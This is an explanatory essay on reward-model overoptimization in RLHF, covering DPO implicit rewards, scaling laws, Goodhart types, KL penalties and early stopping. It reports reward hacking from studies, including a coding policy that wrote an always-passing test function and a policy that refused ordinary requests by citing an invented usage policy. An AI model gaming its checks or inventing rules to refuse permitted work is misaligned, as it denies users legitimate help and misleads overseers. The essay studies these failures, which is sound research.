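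Rafailov and colleagues used this fact to train policies on human preferences without a separate reward model. A labeler's predicted choice depends only on the gap between two scores, so β ln Z(x) cancels, and the chance that the labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

σ( β ln( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − β ln( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) )

Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the policy's weights until these predictions fit the recorded comparisons. The quantity β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) is the policy's *implicit reward*. *From r to Q* (2024) extends the idea to individual tokens. It proves that each reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, which gives the value of choosing a particular next token and then continuing optimally.

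An RLHF policy's probabilities contain an implicit reward (the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model"), but this doesn't show that the policy has adopted the reward as its goal, because every finetuned model has an implicit reward in this sense. If developers finetuned a model to imitate cookery books, with no reward involved, the ratio of its new probabilities to its old ones would be high for recipes, and the finetuned model would be the optimal policy for the "reward" defined by that ratio. An implicit reward describes how a model's probabilities have changed. It would be an operative objective only if it also played a part in how the model chooses its answers.

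Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can encode a standard without meeting it. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on pairs of routes through a graph. In each pair, the preferred route was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start, and the other route was not. On new pairs, the trained model's implicit reward was higher for the correct route 99.3% of the time. But when the researchers asked the model to generate Hamiltonian cycles, it didn't produce a single correct one, even for graphs it had trained on.

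This is possible because the implicit reward measures the relative change in an answer's probability. If the reference model gives a correct answer one time in a billion, training can make that answer twenty times as likely, and the model will still almost never give it. The experiment shows that a model's outputs need not follow a standard that can be recovered from its probabilities. It doesn't show what a more capable model would pursue, because this model failed through lack of ability.

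### Where the idealization fails

All of these results describe a policy that maximizes the objective exactly, which real training does not do. The derivation lets the policy be any distribution, but a network can produce only the distributions that its weights allow, and the optimal one may not be among them, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also has to search for a good policy using a limited number of samples, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as one approximate optimizer of the objective.

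Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward and DPO had only comparisons. Since both methods have the same objective, the PPO policies can't have been optimal. The test was small, used 2023 implementations and was run by DPO's developers, so the size of the gap may be different in current systems.

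The gap between formula and training is likely to be widest for rare exploits. In the formula, a response's probability grows according to its score, even if the reference model would give that response only once in a billion attempts. Training can't reinforce the response until the policy generates it. Approximating the formula by sampling has the same limitation. Aouad and colleagues tested an exponential tilt by reweighting 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model. A response with a probability of one in 100,000 would be missing from about 92% of sets of that size. A real policy may therefore start producing an exploit much later than the formula implies, or never. It may also do so sooner, if reinforcing similar responses makes the exploit more likely.

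Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning experiments, so the formula doesn't directly describe the policies they measured. With β at zero, the exact optimum would give only the highest-scoring response.

New prompts are a more serious problem for conclusions about goals. The training objective averages over prompts in the training distribution, so it doesn't constrain what a policy does on any other prompt. Behavior there depends on how the network generalizes. The same is true of the cases that would distinguish the three readings, such as a change of grader or a policy's belief that nobody is scoring it.

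Real networks can generalize very differently from the exact solution. Razin and colleagues trained several small models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement with a statement over four expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. Separate reward models ranked all the paraphrases correctly, but implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly, almost completely reversing the preference. Training had raised the probability of particular words, which lowered the implicit reward of sentences that expressed the same view in other words.

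In a larger test, models trained on general chat data did not show the same weakness on new subjects. Their implicit rewards ranked answers about mathematics and code at least as well as separate reward models did. All of these models learned from fixed comparisons rather than through PPO, so the exact figures may not apply to RLHF policies. But the reversal could not happen at the exact optimum, where the implicit reward matches the reward for every response. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that implicit rewards are poorly calibrated for responses the reference model rarely gives, including many exploits. Recovering a reward from a real model is therefore much harder than the formula implies.

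The formula doesn't show whether even a perfectly trained policy has adopted the learned reward as its goal, because it specifies the policy's probabilities but not the computation that produces them. The β = 1 distribution from the example could come from a network that has learned which kinds of answer to give to which kinds of prompt, or from one that predicts how its grader would score each candidate answer. Both would have the same KL divergence and implicit reward, but only the second would have an operative objective.

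The formula gives the selection argument a little extra support. A network that matches the formula closely on a wide range of prompts has to reproduce the reward model's preferences in detail, and one way to do that is to predict the reward model's scores. But general habits that score well on most prompts could also come close to matching the formula.

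## What scaling experiments on overoptimization measured

In theory, reweighting a model's answers can make the gold reward rise and then fall without giving the model a goal. Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in real language models, using two methods to optimize against the same reward models. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n can't give the model a new goal because it never changes the weights, so any effect seen under best-of-n can occur without a new goal.

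### The 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues' gold standard was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons. Their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, so the labels contained no random error. They set aside 10% of the 100,000 comparisons for testing. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and 6 billion in a few. They shifted the scores to give the starting policy an average of zero, so a positive gold score means an improvement over that policy.

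One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it ranked a description of a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it ranked an answer about potholes highest. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, above the sponge, which shows that the gold model also makes mistakes. Scores on single questions are erratic, and clean trends appear only in averages over many questions.

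The team compared gold scores with the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, one can work out this divergence without running the model. Rank all possible responses by proxy score, and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Keeping the best of n draws makes a response at position u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the responses that win gives

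KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 0.19 nats for n = 2, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10.0 for n = 60,000. The formula assumes that no two samples tie. If a model always gave the same answer, for example, the divergence would be zero for any n.

Gao and colleagues found that one formula described the average gold score under best-of-n and a slightly different one described it under reinforcement learning. The first row of the table gives both formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The other rows follow from these formulas by calculus.

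| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gold score is back to zero | α / β | e^(α/β) |

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β how strongly it then declines. Researchers estimate both from data, separately for each method. Under best-of-n, the gold score falls back to its starting value when the divergence reaches four times its level at the score's peak. Under reinforcement learning, the multiple is about 7.4.

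Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. For reinforcement learning, they fitted a separate formula to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest. This test was weaker because they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula. They also doubted that the reinforcement learning formula holds near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

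The coefficients depended mainly on the proxy. As proxies grew, β fell smoothly under both methods, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy size. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not change it. The point at which overoptimization begins therefore largely reflects how good the reward model is.

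### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Gao and colleagues interpreted their curves using a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides Goodhart's law into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, the highest-scoring responses are partly good and partly lucky. When both parts follow normal distributions, the expected gold score is

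E[gold | proxy] = E[gold] + (proxy − E[proxy]) · Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(error) )

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. It never falls, so this kind of noise can't explain overoptimization by itself.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimization leads to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping. *Causal* Goodhart happens when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but choosing long answers doesn't make them informative. In these experiments, the effects of causal Goodhart would look much like those of noise.

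Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. They linked regressional Goodhart to α because the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, and the excess of its slope over α indicated how much of the apparent gain was noise. On this interpretation, β falls as proxies grow because larger reward models stay accurate on more unusual responses. This reading of the coefficients is plausible, but the experiments didn't separate the types of Goodhart effect.

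The reinforcement learning formula also predicts the effect of replacing the reward model during training. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be β·d·ln k higher than with a single reward model. The loss that regressional Goodhart causes would remain. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

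In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. This type is closest to the operative objective reading. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see it, because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies", and they warned that their scaling laws might break down once models were. They were judging the models' ability and ran no test for manipulation, so the study is not evidence that its policies lacked a goal. A weak policy that aimed at its score might only exploit the reward model's ordinary errors, and its effects would then look extremal.

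### What best-of-n rules out

Under best-of-n, the gold score rises and then falls as n increases, even though the language model doesn't change. Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores and found similar curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Since best-of-n produces this curve without the model adopting the reward as its goal, a similar curve in a trained policy isn't evidence that the policy has adopted it.

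Best-of-n is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it compares candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, although its objective is in the reward model and not in the language model. A trained policy with similar results might have learned to do a similar search internally. But the results don't show that it did, because a fixed table of probabilities, like the one in the three-answer example, can produce the same rise and fall without searching.

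Reinforcement learning, however, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, and its gold score began to fall at a higher divergence. Best-of-n only picks from what the starting model already produces, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may come from changes that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, such as changes in phrasing. For this reason, Gao and colleagues advised against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

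Plotting gold score against proxy score removes most of the difference between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. The higher peak means that training also got more real improvement out of the same proxy, although the early gap might suggest exploitation. Neither difference is specifically what one would expect from a policy that aimed at its proxy score.

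Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found other differences between best-of-n and reinforcement learning in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the openly available language model Llama-3-8B, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. They measured how much worse a policy did when they optimized it against the proxy instead of the gold standard. Proxies that agreed with the gold standard more often on test comparisons generally produced better policies, but the rank correlation was higher for best-of-n (0.75) than for reinforcement learning (0.61). A proxy's accuracy on middling responses was the most informative for best-of-n, while its accuracy on the best responses mattered more for reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning pushes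 further into the high-scoring range.

Under best-of-n, a proxy's accuracy on one type of prompt, such as mathematics, best predicted how much the policy lost on that type. This pattern did not hold under reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt may influence one another during training. Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, so it can't have this effect, but a trained policy can carry over a habit of giving long answers, or in principle an aim, from one type of prompt to another. The best-of-n comparison therefore shows only that the gold reward would rise and fall even without training, and leaves open what training adds to a policy.

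### What could have pointed to a goal

Two results would have been harder to explain as selection, had they appeared in Gao and colleagues' experiments. First, larger policies might have exploited the proxy more, or sooner, because a policy that works out what its reward model scores highly should get better at this as it becomes more capable. Second, the smooth decline in gold score might have turned into a sudden drop if a policy began to reason about its reward model during training. Gao and colleagues cite work by Alexander Pan and others that found such abrupt transitions in some other reinforcement learning environments as the agents' capability varied.

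Gao and colleagues tested the effect of capability by training policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. They expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which they treated as a measure of how far a policy exploits the proxy, was also almost the same for both. They got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, and they did not report a sudden break in any of the gold curves.

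As one possible explanation, Gao and colleagues use Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account to hypothesize that a larger policy starts with a better prior, meaning a more accurate model of the human demonstrations. The reward model's evidence, including its mistakes, would be the same for larger and smaller policies. This hypothesis fits the bounded correction reading well.

The result is weak evidence against an operative objective. It rests on only two policy sizes, about fivefold apart, and "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that a trend might appear with more. If neither policy could form an accurate idea of what its reward model favoured, a larger policy that aimed at the score could not have used its extra capability to pursue it. The smoothness of the curves is also hard to interpret, since averages over many prompts can hide an abrupt change on a few of them. The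 opposite result would have been ambiguous too, because a larger policy might exploit a proxy faster only by learning all rewarded behaviour, including habits, faster.

The synthetic setup also limits all of these conclusions because it can't reveal when a policy exploits errors in human judgment. A policy trained on real human judgments can, for example, give answers that only appear to do what people asked. In the synthetic setup, the gold standard is itself a reward model, so whatever it scores highly counts as good by definition.

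### The same shape without a separate reward model

Best-of-n shows that overoptimization doesn't require training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, showed that it doesn't require a separate reward model either. They trained policies on recorded human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, using DPO and two similar methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each trained with seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of a gold reward, they measured quality by the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to one from the dataset.

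Under all three methods, this share rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. Policies with loose constraints often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But their best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data gave no reason to prefer the latter.

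In these methods, the policy generates no responses during training and nothing scores its output, so it can't find exploits by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues suggest a different cause for the decline here, which they illustrate with a prompt that has three possible responses, A, B and C. Suppose the dataset contains one comparison where A is preferred to B, one where B is preferred to A, and none that involves C. The loss depends only on how training changes the probability of A relative to B, so a policy that almost always answers C does as well as one that splits its answers evenly between A and B. In a larger toy problem, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were absent from the data.

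In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, the policy tries a bad response and the reward model gives it a high score. If both processes produce the same curve, we can't tell from the curve which one trained the policy, and the curve is even weaker evidence of what the policy has learned.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well the length of a response predicted its implicit reward. Length was a much better predictor for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and at every size it was a better predictor under a tighter KL constraint. They proposed that models with little capacity or a tight KL constraint rely on simple features. The reinforced habits reading would predict this reliance on length, which doesn't require the policy to have any concept of a grader.

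In this study, the 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and, under IPO, showed little or none. One would expect the opposite if more capable policies were better at exploiting a reward. But a DPO policy is also its own implicit reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize, which could account for the whole difference.

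### Reward optimization as selection among random draws

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues gave a mathematical account of how much a policy can gain when preference data are limited. They treat the gold reward of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy may use M comparisons between responses and has a KL budget of K nats. They prove that its average gain in gold reward is at most

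σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also show that, for well-chosen comparisons, some policies come within a constant factor of this limit, so the best achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K).

Both parts of the formula follow from the fact that, for large n, the largest of n draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by about σ√(2 ln n). Keeping the best of n responses uses roughly ln n nats of KL divergence, so a limit of K nats allows a gain of about σ√(2K). This accounts for the early rise in proportion to √KL that Gao and colleagues had observed. Data also limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons provide no information about other responses, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount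 of relevant data, raising it further brings no benefit.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from an unchanged 4-billion-parameter model, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for each number of comparisons, M. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, raising the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would increase it by only about 40%.

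The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the same test, and the difference between the two fits was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. With error-free labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies significantly better. The experiments' firmest finding is that returns to preference data diminish very quickly.

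Aouad and colleagues conclude that reward optimization resembles choosing among random draws using noisy comparisons. That description includes no goal inside the language model, but they studied only selection and left policy training for future work.

The theory puts a ceiling on the gain but doesn't explain why the gold reward falls, because the proxy in its main construction makes the best possible use of the comparisons. Real proxies don't, and their errors cause the decline. The theory also treats responses as independent of one another. Real responses share features such as length and tone, and a trained policy can learn one of these and apply it to new prompts. Because the theory has no such shared features, it can't represent a habit or an aim that carries over to new prompts.

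### Policy size in newer models

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites the finding that policy size hardly matters to help justify using a single policy with 410 million parameters. Newer tests with larger policies give mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the original. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the same answers without influencing training. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three stronger models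 rejected. This share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes, even though the larger policies gave better answers overall.

The mix of errors hardly changed during training either. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 undeserved credits from their four main runs, which used the 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. The most common error, at 33%, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Another 21% were credits for answers that were merely on the right topic. The mix was nearly the same under a grader that made about a seventh as many mistakes. New strategies against the grader might have changed the mix, but they could also have left it as it was, because the categories describe the grader's mistakes more than the policy's methods.

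These policies never saw the criteria during training. With the criteria in its prompt, even the 7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning scored 0.75 out of 1 on medical questions with the stronger graders. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini never scored that high without the criteria. The policies could meet most criteria when told what they were but had not learned to infer them. The study therefore doesn't cover policies that know what their grader checks, which is where aiming for high scores would make the most difference.

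In two other studies, larger or more capable models exploited their graders less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models of up to 32 billion parameters on questions about images and found that reward hacking fell with scale, though the largest model's rate was still 11.9% with the better of two reward designs. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that reward hacking by coding agents falls as their general capability rises, but grows with the length of the task. Its measure of reward hacking never exceeded 21 percentage points on programs of under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 on those of over 25,000 lines. *SpecBench* compares finished models with different training histories, so it can't isolate the effect of policy size. A more capable agent may also hack the reward less because it can do the task properly more often.

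The result that looks most like growing exploitation comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. A 4-billion-parameter judge compared pairs of stories during training, and a fixed 32-billion-parameter model supplied the gold ratings. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the gold ratings of the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Gao and colleagues had expected this earlier decline in larger policies but did not find it.

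However, policy size alone evidently doesn't cause an early decline. With a different judge of the same size, which gave its verdict immediately, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450 and reached the highest gold rating of any configuration in the study. The two judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, and the reasoning judge was more accurate on a fixed test set. Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their data don't identify a mechanism.

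Policies that earned high ratings also wrote very repetitively. When both policy and judge had 4 billion parameters and the judge gave immediate verdicts, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint began with the same line. This looks like a habit that training reinforced across many prompts, but a policy that had inferred what its judge rated highly could also use that line to get a high rating.

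Raychev and colleagues also compared the peaks by training step, whereas Gao and colleagues used KL divergence. An 8-billion-parameter policy may move further from its starting point with each step than a smaller one. If so, the peaks could still fall at similar KL divergences, and the two results would be compatible. Raychev and colleagues' surviving KL records are too incomplete to check this.

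## How KL budgets and early stopping blur the answer

Developers try to release a policy from before its gold reward peaks. They use a KL penalty to keep it close to the reference model, or they stop training when quality stops improving. Such a policy usually behaves well. All three readings predict good behaviour before the peak, so it is weak evidence for any of them, and it doesn't show that the policy never adopted the reward as its goal.

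### What the penalty did to the gold score

In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size and varied the strength of the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. A penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run would have done.

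The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence. This is expected from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which earns the most proxy reward possible for its divergence and changes the initial policy only in ways that affect that reward. But the gold score did not rise with the proxy score, so the penalty widened the gap between them.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Proximal policy optimization also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows its drift from the starting model. This indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on that drift, but Gao and colleagues did not know why.

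Later experiments have had mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Every policy trained against judges that scored without reasoning first ended in severe reward hacking, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics problems, with a small language model as the judge. Without a penalty, the policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With one, it rose to 55.5%. These figures alone don't contradict Gao and colleagues, since the penalty may only have kept the policy from reaching the point of collapse. However,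 the penalty also helped in general instruction-following runs that Ackermann and colleagues stopped early, where a 3-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answers 52.8% of the time with a penalty and 44.2% without one. A penalty is therefore not always equivalent to early stopping.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model in the penalty with the current policy. In theory, training to the exact optimum in each of i rounds gives the same policy as a single round with the penalty weight divided by i. In practice, on summaries of Reddit posts, resets produced higher gold scores than any fixed penalty did at the same divergence from the original model. Two policies can therefore be equally far from the original model but differ in quality because they were trained differently.

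### A stopped run as a censored observation

Statisticians call an observation *censored* when a study ends before the event of interest. If a test of light bulbs ends after 1,000 hours, we know only that a bulb still burning lasts at least that long. Similarly, if developers stop a run while the gold score is rising, they learn that the peak comes later, but not what the policy would have done after it.

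That missing part of the run matters because, before the peak, the policy has been under little pressure to find exploits and researchers have had little chance to see what kind it finds.

Developers often decide when to stop training by looking at quality, rather than stopping after a fixed time, and they release the checkpoint that does best. The released policy's good behaviour is then partly a result of that choice, and would be even if later checkpoints from the same run heavily exploited the reward model.

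Liu and colleagues trained some policies against judges that reasoned before giving a score. These policies' gold scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the outputs of one such policy, they found that it refused ordinary requests, cited an invented usage policy that forbade them, and then praised its own refusal. A developer who stopped training at step 500 would have seen little sign of the later change. Training for the full 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on dozens of processors, which makes early stopping more likely.

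A strong KL penalty can hide a policy's tendencies, as early stopping can. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on programming tasks in which a model could cheat by writing its own test function that always passed. Without a penalty, the model cheated in 49.8% of its responses to prompts like those in training. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating but kept accuracy within 3 points of its level before reinforcement learning. The penalized policy was honest largely because it had hardly changed, so its honesty is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning on that reward tends to produce.

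### Why divergence is a poor gauge of goals

One might hope to use the KL divergence itself as a gauge, and to treat a policy that has moved only a few nats as one that cannot have changed much. Suppose the reference model gives an exploit once in a thousand responses. Training raises this to half of all responses and leaves the relative frequency of the others unchanged. The divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 3.11 − 0.35 = 2.76 nats.

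Best-of-n sampling reaches the same divergence, 2.76 nats, at about n = 42. Even if the exploit always scored highest, best-of-42 would return it only about 4% of the time, because 42 draws seldom include it. The same divergence can therefore correspond to an exploitation rate of 4% or 50%. Gao and colleagues noted more generally that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

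A large divergence can also come from many unimportant changes. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the divergence adds up over them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes the usual implementation, which applies the KL penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end. Suppose training leads a policy to choose one of two equally good synonyms 57% of the time instead of 50%. That adds about 0.01 nats. Over a response with 300 such choices, the total is 3 nats, more than the exploit required in the example above. This is one reason reinforcement learning can use far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same gold score.

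Averaging over prompts hides even more. If a policy diverges from the reference model by 10 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the rest, its average divergence is

0.01 · 10 + 0.99 · 0 = 0.1 nats.

A policy could diverge from the reference model by 10 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the rest. Ten nats is about the divergence of best-of-60,000 sampling, and is enough for the policy to always give a response that the reference model gives once in 22,000 attempts. Yet the average across all prompts would be 0.1 nats, less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. If the 1% were questions on a subject that the reward model judges badly, the policy could exploit the reward model on every one of them and still seem almost unchanged on average.

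The KL penalty also doesn't depend on output quality. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, points out that the penalty does nothing to correct the proxy's ranking of two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that compresses each response into a small set of features relevant to human preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked responses were outliers in these features, far from the responses the model gave before reinforcement learning. Developers can use the share of outliers to decide when to stop training. This share may measure exploitation better than KL divergence does, but the same outliers could come from a habit or from a deliberate attempt to score well.

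### How much reward a tiny budget can buy

For some reward models, no KL budget is small enough to rule out severe exploitation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this by treating the proxy reward as the sum of the gold reward and an error. The result depends on how often the reference model's responses receive extreme scores. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, for every t > 0,

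e^(tx) · P(score > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite average, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε. If the gold reward is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), then as the divergence goes to zero, the average gold reward of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

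The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of extremely high scores by a small amount. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, which is a heavy tail. The reference model then scores above 10,000 once in a trillion responses. A policy that does so once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, scores about 15 points higher on average. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.02 nats. If the policy instead scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, the average gain is about the same, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

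With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above x is e⁻ˣ, this method no longer raises the average reward with little KL divergence. Making scores above 10,000 occur once in a thousand responses raises the average by about 10 points and the divergence by about 10 nats. Using rarer, higher scores doesn't reduce the divergence needed for the same gain. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward is light-tailed, a limit on divergence also limits the gain in average reward, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

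They also proved a more hopeful result, that the gold reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero. This requires that the gold reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, that the gold reward has no upper limit, and that the proxy reward has a continuous distribution.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. Starling's scores for Llama's text and the Pythia model's scores for random text were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random text were also light-tailed.

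Sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was only about 1.9 points above ordinary text, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and would raise its average reward by about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavier tails in the reward distribution.

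These measurements make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for reward models of this kind, but the policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments overoptimized anyway. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality. They give an example in which the gold reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, but for middling ones it has a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance 4. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, yet selecting for ever higher proxy scores brings the average gold reward back to zero, where it started, because nearly all the highest scores belong to middling responses with large positive errors.

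The heavy-tail theorem shows that certain policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would grow together under an ordinary penalty. A bounded reward also prevents the catastrophic case. The more practical concern is an exploit like the one that appeared in half of all responses at a KL divergence of 2.76 nats, since it needs no extreme scores.

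### The case for judging a policy within its budget

One can object that a policy trained with a KL penalty was never trained to maximize the reward model's score alone, because the penalty is part of the quantity that training maximizes. Results under a weaker penalty would therefore describe a different policy. Deployment also normally leaves the weights fixed, so a policy that stayed close to the reference model on its training prompts should stay close on similar prompts in use. If developers only need the policy to behave well on those prompts, a bound that always holds may be all that matters.

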